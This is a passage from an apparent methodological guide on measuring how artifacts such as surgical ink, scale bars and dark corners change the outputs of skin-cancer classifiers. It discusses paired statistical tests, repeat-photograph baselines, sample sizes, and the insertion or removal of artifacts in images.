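An ordinary chi-squared test would treat the 107 unmarked pictures, with 17 false positives, and the 107 marked ones, with 58, as pictures of 214 different moles. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that this test assumes independent observations. The test gives χ² = 34.5 on the Heidelberg totals whatever the values of b and c, which understates the evidence if c = 0 and overstates it if c = 17.

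The loss is usually greater when researchers compare the scores themselves. Nevi differ widely, and an unpaired test treats all of that variation as noise. For example, the scores of 20 nevi might have a standard deviation of 0.25, both with and without ink. If ink raises the scores by 0.05 on average, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the unpaired standard error is 0.25 × √(2/20), or 0.079, which is larger than the effect. The paired standard error is 0.05/√20, or 0.011, so the same effect is easy to detect.

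The usual paired test for scores is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the changes by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the rank total of the increases with that of the decreases. This suits an experiment like Heidelberg's, where some scores rose sharply and others barely changed, because a few very large changes affect the result less than they would affect an average.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any of these measures. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses a bootstrap to compare models' answers on original and edited images. The computer draws cases at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the result. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep the two images of a case together.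 If some patients contributed several moles, it should also keep each patient's moles together, because moles on the same skin, photographed in the same session, are not independent.

### How much scores move without ink

Some of the Heidelberg researchers later used the same product line to measure how much scores vary when the skin is not marked with ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues used Moleanalyzer pro to analyze 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions in 233 patients. They photographed each lesion repeatedly, at two magnifications and with the camera turned in steps of 90 degrees.

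| | Repeat photographs without ink | Photographs before and after ink |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 385, of which 74 were malignant | 107 benign nevi |
| Mean absolute change in score | 0.102 | At least 0.38 |
| Class changes | 7.5% | 38% to 70% |

Ink was associated with score changes almost four times as large as those between ordinary repeat photographs, and with class changes at least five times as frequent. At a rate of 7.5%, about 8 of the 107 nevi would have changed class without ink.

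However, the two studies used different cameras and possibly different software versions. The repeat study used a FotoFinder ATBM Master. The network in the ink study was trained on more than 120,000 images, while a later Heidelberg paper, *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, gives 129,487 for the same product. Those descriptions could refer to one network or to two.

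Case mix matters most for class changes. A nevus that scores 0.03 will almost never cross a threshold of 0.5 because of a slightly different photograph, but one that scores 0.45 easily could. Borderline scores may also be less stable. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, which compared images of the same patient from the same visit, model outputs differed most near the boundaries between classes. If the 2018 study included many borderline nevi, its true baseline was above 7.5%.

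The rate at which nevi change class between repeat photographs would have to be implausibly high to explain the result. If 30% of the nevi, or 32 of them, changed class between any two photographs, the changes would go both ways and the net change would usually be within about 11 of zero. The observed net change was 41. The repeat study's baseline rate of change is also rather high because the study mixed angles and magnifications, and agreement was highest when the researchers took the same picture again.

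The repeat study also gives an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.872. Roughly speaking, 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between lesions and 13% from differences between photographs of the same lesion. If marked and unmarked scores were correlated that strongly, an unpaired study would need nearly eight times as many moles in each group to estimate the mean change as precisely as a paired one. Pairing would help less if ink moved some scores a lot and others very little, because that would weaken the correlation.

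### Earlier tests with repeated and rotated pictures

Young, Fernandez and colleagues had already found this instability in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021). They built melanoma classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard test images, then gave them several pictures of the same lesion from a single visit. For 24 of 79 lesions (30%), one representative model's diagnosis depended on the picture. This is much higher than 7.5%, but the test was much harsher. The pictures could differ in angle and magnification, and some lesions had more than two, which gave more chances for a disagreement. The threshold also differed (0.209 instead of 0.5).

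Young and colleagues also altered single pictures by rotating or flipping them or by changing the brightness or contrast. The median change in score was only 0.014, but the predicted class changed under at least one alteration for 16 of 101 lesions in one test set, which the median alone would have hidden. This result is more surprising because the classifiers had seen the same kinds of alteration during training.

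Altered copies are a poor substitute for real repeat photographs. Also in 2021, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues tested three network designs on software-made changes and on natural differences between photographs (*Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*). All three were unstable on both. Three remedies, including training on extra altered images, helped noticeably with the software-made changes but only slightly with the natural ones. A classifier's output could therefore look stable under digital rotation and still vary from one real photograph to the next, and an ink study has to allow for that variation.

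The largest set of real repeat photographs comes from *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (Hekler, Maron and colleagues, 2023). Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals photographed each of 656 suspicious lesions six times, varying the angle, position and type of light and avoiding skin markings. The researchers trained their own classifier on public images. The gap between a lesion's highest and lowest scores averaged 0.094 across two photographs and 0.149 across three. Adding a third photograph can widen the gap but cannot narrow it, so a baseline should use the same number of photographs as the ink test it is compared with. The two-photograph average is close to the 0.102 from Heidelberg, despite the different classifier and cameras.

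Averaging the scores from three real photographs reduced the gap between two such averages to 0.066, from 0.094 for single photographs. Averaging over one photograph and its digitally altered copies did not produce a similar reduction. Researchers studying ink could take three photographs before marking and three after, then compare the average scores. This takes a few more seconds per mole and leaves less photographic noise in dᵢ.

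Researchers who want a baseline for their own classifier may not need new patients. University Hospital Basel's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* is a public collection of 585 images, in 117 series of five, from a test of two commercial classifiers on moles on the torso. Anyone can run another classifier on them for non-commercial purposes, but a clinic with different cameras or patients would do better to collect its own images.

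Other fields need their own figures. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* tested a program that sorts phone photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate and precancer. Two pictures from the same visit gave the same result for 79% of the patients. Most of the disagreements were between neighboring categories, but 23 of 920 patients had one picture classed as normal and the other as precancer. If adding an artifact changed a fifth of this program's results, that would be unremarkable, because a repeat picture alone changes about as many, but the same change would be alarming for Moleanalyzer pro.

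### A rate inside the baseline can still hide an effect

Subtracting the baseline rate of class changes from the rate with ink is a poor way to estimate small effects. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains why for AI agents that make clinical decisions. These agents can give different answers to the same question, so even an identical input needs a baseline from repeated runs.

The same mathematics applies to photographs. Suppose a model flags a borderline nevus in 30% of its unmarked photographs and 40% of its marked ones. Two unmarked photographs get different classifications with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and two marked ones with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, so the average baseline is 45%. For one unmarked and one marked photograph, the probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%. A real shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point to the rate of class changes. In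 general, the excess is the square of the shift, which here is 0.1² = 0.01.

Using only the disagreement between unmarked photographs as the baseline can even give the wrong sign. If ink raised the chance that the classifier flags a photograph from 60% to 70%, marked and unmarked photographs would disagree 46% of the time, but two unmarked ones would disagree 48% of the time, so the classifier would look more stable with ink than without it.

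Counting the direction of the changes avoids most of this problem. In the first example, the chance of going from cleared to flagged is 28% and the chance of the reverse is 18%, so the full 10 points appear in the net change, and McNemar's test can detect an effect that disappears in the overall rate. The test allows for random variation between photographs, which is equally likely to push a nevus either way, but not for a consistent difference between earlier and later photographs, such as skin that has reddened from handling. It would be useful to take two unmarked photographs of each nevus and then a marked one, so that each nevus has its own baseline.

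### How many moles a test needs

The Heidelberg effect was so large that between 18 and 36 nevi would probably have been enough to detect it, depending on the true split of the class changes. A newer classifier may have a weaker response to ink, and a study of it would have to be larger. Researchers can estimate the number of pairs with a formula published by R. J. Connor in 1987, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses:

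n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − δ²)]² / δ²

Here p is the share of pairs that change class in either direction, and δ is the net loss of specificity. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of size δ. If 10% of the nevi change class and specificity falls by 5 points, the formula gives 312 pairs. About 23 of those nevi would become false positives, and about 8 would stop being false positives.

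The answer depends heavily on how many changes go in the harmless direction. All three rows below have the same 5-point loss.

| Become false positives | Stop being false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 312 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 626 |

Extra class changes in both directions add noise without adding to the effect, so better photographs, or averages of several, can greatly reduce the number of pairs a study needs. A small pilot study would give a rough value for p, and a command such as Stata's *power pairedproportions* can then do the calculation. With 107 pairs and class changes in 10% of them, a study would have 80% power only for losses of about 8.5 points or more.

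### When nothing seems to change

Suppose a company repeats the experiment with a new version of its classifier, and none of the 107 nevi changes class. The true rate of class changes could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes in 107 independent pairs is (1 − p)^107, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.8%. A true rate near 2.8% is therefore compatible with the result, and would mean about 280 changed diagnoses in a screening program that photographed 10,000 marked nevi. Bringing this upper limit below 1% would take 299 pairs without a class change.

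A non-significant McNemar test is even weaker evidence of safety, because a small study can easily miss a real loss. To show safety, the company would need to set an equivalence margin in advance. For specificity, it might accept a change of up to 5 percentage points, or 50 more false alarms per 1,000 nevi. It could claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay between −5 and +5 points. An interval from −2 to +3 would pass, but one from −1 to +8 would fail even though it includes zero.

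If ink had no effect and 7.5% of nevi changed class through ordinary variation, the study would need about 257 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 2 points, it would need about 1,600 pairs. Choosing a wide margin to save money would make the test easier to pass and the claim less useful to a clinic, so the published result should include the reason the chosen loss is tolerable.

If 20 nevi became false positives and 20 others stopped being false positives, specificity would not change, yet 40 patients would have received a different diagnosis. A study of whether an individual patient's result can be trusted therefore needs a second margin, for how much more often the AI's classifications may change than they do between repeat photographs of the same moles.

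## Adding scale bars, frames and other artifacts to existing images

Researchers can avoid variation between photographs by adding the artifact with software, because the edited copy is identical to the original outside the artifact. They then need to consider that variation only when judging whether an effect is large enough to matter in clinical use.

Adding artifacts to existing images requires only one photograph per lesion, so a test can use archives of tens of thousands of images, including pictures of melanomas that surgeons removed years ago. Researchers can show the same lesion with a thin ruler, a thick ruler and a dark frame in turn, choosing the size and position of each. The main drawback is that added artifacts can look less realistic than those in original photographs.

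### Cutting, pasting and drawing

The experimenter either draws the artifact or cuts it out of another photograph. Cutting requires a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the artifact. The software then calculates each pixel of the edited image:

new pixel = α × artifact + (1 − α) × original

Here α is 1 inside the mask, 0 outside it, and in between at a soft edge or where the artifact is translucent. If the skin has a red value of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the ink has 80, and α is 0.6, the new red value is 128. The software does the same for green and blue.

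Drawing masks by hand is slow, but Wegley and colleagues have published them for 3,445 images with rulers, 621 with ink and 9,187 with vignetting, a darkening toward the edge of the picture. Masks used for pasting need accurate outlines, because one that is too loose copies a rim of the donor's skin along with the artifact, and one that is too tight misses part of the artifact.

Dark corners are easier to draw. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, used two versions of them. For the simple version, they painted everything outside a circle black, which left a hard edge. For the more realistic one, they blurred that picture and then restored the original pixels inside a slightly smaller circle, so that the image darkens gradually toward the corners.

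Ink and rulers are harder to imitate. Real ink settles into creases in the skin and is lit the same way as the mole, whereas a pasted mark keeps the lighting and sharpness of the photograph it came from. The seam around a pasted mark might alone change the score. Researchers could check this by pasting in a ruler-shaped piece of plain skin, which adds a seam but no ruler. They should also save the unedited picture in the same way as the edited one, since JPEG compression slightly alters pixels throughout an image.

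If an added ruler covers part of the mole, the score may change for that reason alone. Adding a ruler to an image that already has one, as many ISIC 2019 images do, doesn't test the effect of having a ruler.

In the Heidelberg check on 20 nevi, digital ink raised scores about as much as real ink, but that result may not hold for other artifacts. Pewton and colleagues mention two kinds of scale bar, physical rulers and measurement overlays. Where imaging software draws the overlay, a researcher can reproduce it almost exactly, so realism is hardly an issue.

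### Six scale bars on the same lesions

The Heidelberg group tested scale bars from different manufacturers on Moleanalyzer pro in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021). They used images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, the same numbers as in the ink study. They made six copies of each image, each with a different digital bar, and kept one without a bar, for 910 images in all. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

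| Measure | No scale bar | With scale bars |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 87.9% (94 of 107 nevi cleared) | 0% to 43.9% with four of the bars (0 to 47 cleared) |
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (20 of 23 melanomas flagged) | 87.0% to 95.7% (20 to 22 flagged) |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.520 to 0.848 with two of the bars |

Even the mildest of the four harmful bars increased false alarms from 13 to 60, about as many as real ink had caused. The worst bar made the classifier flag all 107 nevi. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7%, so the classifier still missed at least one melanoma, which must have scored lower than every nevus in the study.

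An AUC of 0.520 is hardly better than guessing. With the scale bar, the melanoma scored higher in only about 1,280 of the 2,461 melanoma–nevus pairs, down from about 2,345 without it.

The other two bars did not significantly reduce specificity. Since the lesions and the classifier were the same throughout, the differences must come from the bars. Testing only one bar could have suggested either that the product ignored rulers or that it was useless on any image with a scale, depending on the bar chosen. A test of rulers therefore needs several of them, preferably those that appear in the clinic's own photographs.

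Some of the bars may have appeared with melanoma more often than others in the training images. But none of the seven image sets contained a control mark, so the network may instead have reacted more to some shapes than others, whether or not those shapes were in the training images.

Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for the network unless the developer has taken specific measures to counter their effect. If imaging software adds the bar, the simplest solution is to send the network the original image.

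### Dark corners and a shift of all the scores

The group's test of dark corners gave a milder result. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) added small, medium or large dark corners to images of 233 lesions photographed without them. Moleanalyzer pro performed about as well with small and medium corners as with none. Large corners changed the results as follows (the counts are again calculated).

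| Measure | No dark corners | Large dark corners |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions flagged | 6 of 173 | 21 of 173 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 54 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 0.961 | 0.962 |

Specificity fell by almost 9 points while the AUC stayed the same, which happens when an artifact raises the scores without changing their order.

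The table uses four invented lesions. In the third column, the artifact multiplies every lesion's predicted odds of melanoma by 4, so their ranking stays the same. In the last column, the artifact changes the ranking.

| Lesion | No artifact | Odds multiplied by 4 | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus A | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Nevus B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Melanoma C | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
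| Melanoma D | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses melanoma C when there is no artifact. When the artifact multiplies the odds by 4, the classifier finds C but also flags nevus B. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 on the clean images would have the same effect, because a score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which the artifact turns into even odds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 on the altered images would classify all four lesions correctly. No threshold can do this for the last column, because any threshold that catches both melanomas also flags nevus A.

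With large dark corners added, the classifier found four more cancers and raised 15 more false alarms, much as it would with a lower threshold. The gain in sensitivity could easily be chance, since the exact P value would be .125 even if all four changes went in the same direction. Two scale bars reduced the AUC, which means they made the classifier worse at ranking cancers above non-cancers. At least two of the other bars lowered specificity without a significant fall in AUC, which is closer to the effect of a lower threshold.

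A shift is easy to correct only if every image has the same artifact. Real collections are mixed, and about a third of the ISIC 2019 images have dark corners. In the invented example, nevus B with the artifact scores 0.63, higher than melanoma C without it. If a clinic had both versions of all four lesions, the AUC over all eight images would be 0.94, even though it is 1 within the four images with the artifact and within the four without it. The AUC of 0.962 from Sies and colleagues comes from a set in which every picture had large dark corners, so it could overstate performance in a clinic where only some do.

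The paired design also matters here because only a comparison on the same lesions can separate the effect of dark corners from the difficulty of the cases. In the 2026 study of repeat photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the same product had a specificity of 87.8% on ordinary baseline images. That is almost identical to its specificity on images with large dark corners, presumably because the benign lesions in that study were harder to classify.

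### A red circle as a control mark

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, included the kind of control mark that the Heidelberg ink and scale-bar tests lacked. They fine-tuned a DenseNet121 network on skin lesions (AUC 0.869), then tested three additions separately on 884 randomly chosen benign and malignant images.

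The black frame had the same size and position in every image, while the ruler marks varied slightly in size, angle and position. The red circle, placed at random on the skin or the lesion, was the control. Red circles do not occur naturally in the skin-image collections the researchers considered, so the network could not have learned that they predict melanoma.

| Added mark | Average change, benign | Average change, malignant | Largest change, benign | Largest change, malignant |
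|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 points | 30.8 points | 63.7 points | 62.4 points |
| Ruler | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 19.9 points | 22.0 points |
| Red circle | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 12.8 points | 15.5 points |

One point is 0.01 on the malignancy score. Adding the frame raised the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228. Mikołajczyk and colleagues divided the increase of 197 by 884 to get 22.3%. If the 884 lesions include the malignant ones, as the description suggests, the share of benign lesions that changed class is higher than 22.3%.

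On benign lesions, the frame's average effect was about 20 times the circle's, so a general reaction to novelty is unlikely to explain it. The ruler's average effect was no larger than the circle's, so the averages are no evidence that the network had learned to use rulers. However, the largest change from a ruler exceeded the largest from a circle by about 7 points in both groups, which is less reassuring.

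The circle is an imperfect control for the black frame, which changes far more of the picture and also hides the skin at the edges. A frame of the same size in a color missing from the training data, such as bright green, would be a fairer comparison. A good control for the ruler might be a line of similar length and darkness without the regular ticks.

A circle placed on the lesion switched the prediction from benign to malignant for about 1.5% of the images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that the circle might resemble the blobs, dots and streaks that doctors look for in melanoma, so its effect may not be due to novelty alone. Keeping all the control marks outside the lesion would make them less likely to be mistaken for these features.

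*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the same idea using a newer method, a generative model that changes the X-ray view. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, planting a link between the diagnosis and the view at ten different strengths. The stronger the link, the more diagnoses switched when the model changed the view. The number switched by random, non-generative alterations stayed about the same at every strength, so the classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any change in the image.

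### Rulers and frames can push scores either way

A small average change can hide large changes in opposite directions. In a follow-up study, *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) added each of 25 artifacts to every test image: five frames, five rulers and 15 patterns of hair. They used masks to copy the hair and rulers from real photographs.

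The classifier, an EfficientNet-B2, was trained on 30,118 images and tested on 7,530, about 1,000 of them malignant. The table gives the average number of class changes per version of the artifact for the model trained only on real images.

| Added artifact | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 24 (2.4%) | 104 (1.6%) |
| Ruler | 76 (7.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Dense hair | 90 (8.8%) | 19 (0.3%) |
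| Short hair | 67 (6.5%) | 10 (0.2%) |

Adding rulers mostly changed the classification of cancers from malignant to benign. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm because a doctor who trusts the result may leave a melanoma in place. The six bars in the Heidelberg study mainly caused false alarms, so a clinic can't use a result for one classifier to predict which mistakes another will make.

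Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, and large frames did the opposite. The five rulers' effects varied so much that the average describes them poorly. The rulers switched the predictions for 81 images on average, but the median was 29, so at least one ruler must have switched about 160 or more.

The direction of the change could also depend on the training images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained another version of the classifier with extra malignant images from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic pictures. In that version, a thin ruler at the bottom of the image switched predictions from benign to malignant, although most rulers still shifted predictions from malignant toward benign.

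The researchers had also labeled 2,000 real images by hand, half of them malignant. Frames appeared on 251 malignant lesions and 57 benign ones, which fits the tendency of large frames to raise the score. Rulers appeared on 287 malignant and 211 benign lesions, yet inserting a ruler mostly lowered the score, so their frequency alone was not enough to predict the effect of adding one. The five chosen rulers may have looked like those on benign lesions, or they may have covered something important.

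Frames were much less harmful here than in 2020, when they changed the classification of 197 of at most 884 benign lesions. The newer network had a different design, and its average included thin frames, which tended to lower scores. The study doesn't separate these possible explanations.

### Three kinds of network

Some networks locate the lesion as well as classifying it, which might make them less sensitive to objects elsewhere in the image. Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl compared three network designs in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts* (2022). They made templates of common artifacts from three public collections and superimposed the templates on dermoscopic images.

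The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the same as sensitivity. Like the AUC, this area summarizes performance across all thresholds.

| Network | What it does | Loss when every test image had added artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Classifies the whole image | 0.030 |
| Faster R-CNN | Draws a box around the lesion and classifies it | 0.045 |
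| Mask R-CNN | Also outlines the lesion pixel by pixel | 0.011 |

Mask R-CNN's performance dropped the least, but Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes instead of outlines, did worse than the network that only classifies. Katsch and colleagues suggest that networks that outline objects may help counter artifacts. The result is a reason to test that idea further, but three networks are too few to show that outlining caused the difference.

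The losses became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test images had added artifacts, but artifacts can still be unsafe in a clinic where fewer images have them. If an artifact affects only the image that contains it, the risk to a patient whose photograph includes a ruler doesn't depend on how many other photographs have one. Yet a test set with artifacts in one image in ten will show roughly a tenth of the loss it would show if every image had one, which is hard to detect. Comparing each altered image with its original avoids this problem because the unaltered images no longer dilute the loss.

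The area under the precision–recall curve also depends only on ranking, so a uniform shift in scores like the one in the invented example would not change it. A network whose area drops only slightly could still produce many more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

### From one dose to several

Inserting an artifact at several strengths gives a dose–response curve. Sies and colleagues used dark corners of three sizes. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) varied blur and discoloration to find how much a classifier could tolerate. They cropped the images first, partly because early versions of their networks had learned to use the colored disks beside many nevi.

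They trained two networks, Wide ResNet and Inception v3, and changed the test images in small steps. The table gives Wide ResNet's specificity when it catches 84% of melanomas. On the unchanged images, its specificity was 85%.

| Change to the image | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur in all directions | 83% | 74% | 54% | 35% |
| Blur in one direction, as from a moving camera | 84% | 80% | 72% | 63% |
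| More blue | 82% | 77% | 72% | 67% |
| More red | 84% | 81% | 79% | 77% |

Specificity stayed at 82% at 0.8 and 1.2 times the original brightness, but fell to 72% at 0.6 times and 74% at 1.4 times. Testing only one mild change would have missed these drops.

Petrie and colleagues counted an image change as unacceptable if it reduced performance by more than the gap between expert and average dermatologists in earlier studies. For Wide ResNet, the drop in performance stayed within that gap at the weakest level of blur but exceeded it at the next, so the limit for blur was between the two. A device could use such limits to reject an image and ask for another photograph. But the researchers did not know how closely the strengths of their simulated changes matched those in real smartphone pictures, and needed to measure real images to find out.

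Blur removes details of the lesion, so even a classifier that uses only the lesion should do worse. A color shift can also distort signs of melanoma. Petrie's results therefore measure tolerance of poor images and don't show that the networks had learned a shortcut. Ink or a ruler placed beside the lesion leaves all the medical evidence intact, so a change in score is easier to interpret as reliance on the added mark.

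How much an artifact seems to matter also depends on how performance is measured. Petrie and colleagues held sensitivity constant, so they in effect chose a new threshold for each condition. Measured this way, the large dark corners would look almost harmless, since they barely changed the AUC. A company that sells a classifier with a fixed threshold should therefore also report specificity at that threshold.

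Testing more doses helps when the response changes direction as the dose increases, as it did with thin and large frames. Suppose a lesion scores 0.40 without a frame and 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 as the frame grows. Comparing only the first and last images shows no change, but the four steps change the score by 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.10.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, refine this calculation. They estimate the slope of the score at each dose and average the absolute values of the slopes. Random fluctuations can also produce steep slopes, so they shuffle the scores among the doses 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives an unusual result. Their method works on a single image, so it can help find lesions whose response is hidden in the average across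 images.

A test of ink markings could vary the line's width, its darkness or its distance from the mole. Varying one of these at a time would show more about what affects the AI's output than adding more ink would. Software can do this hundreds of times on an image of the same lesion.

### Insertion tests of newer models

The networks in the 2020–2022 studies take only an image as input. Many newer systems are multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether purple ink affects one such model, the small, open OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. The team calculated the probability the model gave to the answer "malignant" when asked about a skin lesion.

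An analysis of the model's internal activity had suggested that ink mattered only for some combinations of skin type and prompt. To check this, the researchers generated pictures of plain skin and used software to draw blue and purple dots on them.

| Prompt | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Dots raised the malignancy score | Dots raised the malignancy score |
| Question plus solved examples | Dots no longer had this effect | Dots raised the malignancy score |

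Adding examples to the prompt changed how much the model relied on ink, even though its weights stayed the same. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. A hospital testing a multimodal model would therefore need to use the exact prompt it plans to use with patients, and repeat the test whenever the examples change.

The test used plain skin, which isolates the effect of the dots but doesn't measure how often they would change the diagnosis of a real mole. Repeating the test on photographs of moles would measure that, and using yellow dots as a control would help distinguish a learned response to ink from a general response to colored spots.

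*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested a wider range of models, including MedGemma, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered medical images. When the models answered questions about images without task-specific training, blur reduced accuracy the most, by around 8 percentage points. Simulated X-ray artifacts had a moderate effect. Gemini was the most accurate model on clean images (67.0%) but had the largest relative drop (54%), whereas GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and had a relative drop of 12%.

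These are losses in overall accuracy, so they don't show how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are older than the models their companies now offer. Many current multimodal models can give different answers to the same image, so tests of them also need a baseline from repeated runs, even when the two images match exactly outside the artifact.

No published study appears to have tested a 2025 or 2026 version of Moleanalyzer pro by adding artifacts to existing images. Repeating the scale-bar experiment would require only the 910 existing images and access to the current software.

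## Removing artifacts by cropping or masking

The reverse test starts with a photograph that already contains the artifact. Researchers remove the artifact and check whether the score changes. The ink, ruler or frame is real, with a size and position that occur in practice, so it looks realistic. The weak point is the edited image, because nobody knows what the skin under a ruler looked like, and a removal method has to either discard that part of the picture or invent it. Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted their frames and rulers partly because removal is much harder.

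### Four methods and their side effects

| Method | What happens to the artifact | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Disappears with the part of the picture around it | The lesion looks larger to the network, some skin is lost, and the cut may clip the lesion |
| Blacking out | Disappears under a black shape | The shape has hard edges and still shows where the artifact was |
| Segmenting the lesion | Disappears with everything else outside the lesion | All context is lost, the lesion gets an artificial border, and artifacts lying on the lesion remain |
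| Filling in | Gives way to pixels calculated from its surroundings | The patch is unnaturally smooth, and the lesion's edge may blur where the two touch |

Two standard filling methods are Telea's and Navier–Stokes. Telea's works inward from the edge of the gap and sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of nearby known pixels. Navier–Stokes uses equations from fluid dynamics to continue lines of equal brightness into the gap. Both suit a thin pen line better than a wide frame, because the middle of a wide gap is far from any real skin.

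Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, compared six ways of removing text and calipers. Their classifiers had to recognize which part of the fetus a scan showed, which the layout of the calipers reveals. Black boxes hide the calipers but preserve much of this layout. A classifier trained on untreated scans was right on 85.6% of scans without markings. Training on scans with black boxes raised this to 91.7%, and training on scans filled in by Telea's method raised it to 93.8%. Two neural networks built to remove markings did no better than the simple fills. These figures compare separately trained classifiers, so they show which method cleans training data best but don't measure how much a single model relies on markings. *Blind Inpainting with Object-aware Discrimination for Artificial Marker Removal* (2023) tested one lesion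 detector, trained on marked ultrasound images, before and after filling in the markers, and found that it depended on them.

A removal test needs its own control, because the fill itself might change the score. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, includes a good example. The researchers used Telea's method to fill in the region containing the evidence for a diagnosis, then filled in a region of the same shape and area elsewhere in the image. The second fill had little effect. The equivalent control for a ruler would be to fill in a ruler-shaped strip of plain skin.

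Generative models can produce a more convincing background, but they may also alter the patient's anatomy. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels outside the hand from 200 children's X-rays. The model could redraw the whole image, and it made the bones look more mature. The average error of a program that estimates bone age rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months. Anyone using these image pairs to test reliance on labels would have wrongly attributed the increase to the labels rather than the redrawn bones.

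### Removing everything around the lesion

Segmentation removes every artifact beside the lesion without anyone having to list them. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, tested whether removing the surroundings makes a classifier less accurate. They trained networks on whole or segmented images from two collections, ISIC 2017 and HAM, which has far fewer artifacts, and repeated each training run five times. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

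| Test images | HAM, whole | HAM, segmented | ISIC, whole | ISIC, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the training images | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| From other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| All 688 | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |

The surroundings helped a little on images from the same collection and were useless or harmful elsewhere, as would be expected if the classifiers had learned shortcuts specific to one collection. But most of the large gain for HAM came from PH2, the Portuguese set in which nearly every image has dark corners. On images from two German hospitals, both kinds of segmented classifier did worse than the corresponding whole-image classifiers, perhaps because the automatic outlines were poor there.

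Segmentation discards some legitimate evidence. Sun-damaged skin and extra blood vessels around a lesion are both associated with a higher risk of cancer. If removing the surroundings changes a classifier's scores, the cause may be the loss of a ruler or of a medically relevant clue, and the test can't distinguish the two.

The choice of outline also affects the results. Maron and colleagues tested the classifiers trained on segmented images on PH2 lesions cut out along a dermatologist's outline instead of the software's. For the ISIC-trained classifiers, specificity fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, while sensitivity barely changed. The lesions and classifiers were the same, so the slightly different border caused the 19-point drop, half the loss that real ink caused in Heidelberg. Training had presumably fitted the networks to the borders that the software draws.

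### Cropping out dark corners

The same study includes a true before-and-after test. The whole-image classifiers trained on HAM had flagged more than two-thirds of the nevi in PH2, so the researchers cropped every PH2 picture just enough to remove the dark corners and ran the same classifiers again.

| Classifiers trained on | Sensitivity, original → cropped | Specificity, original → cropped |
|---|---|---|
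| HAM | 95.5% → 93.5% | 30.9% → 65.8% |
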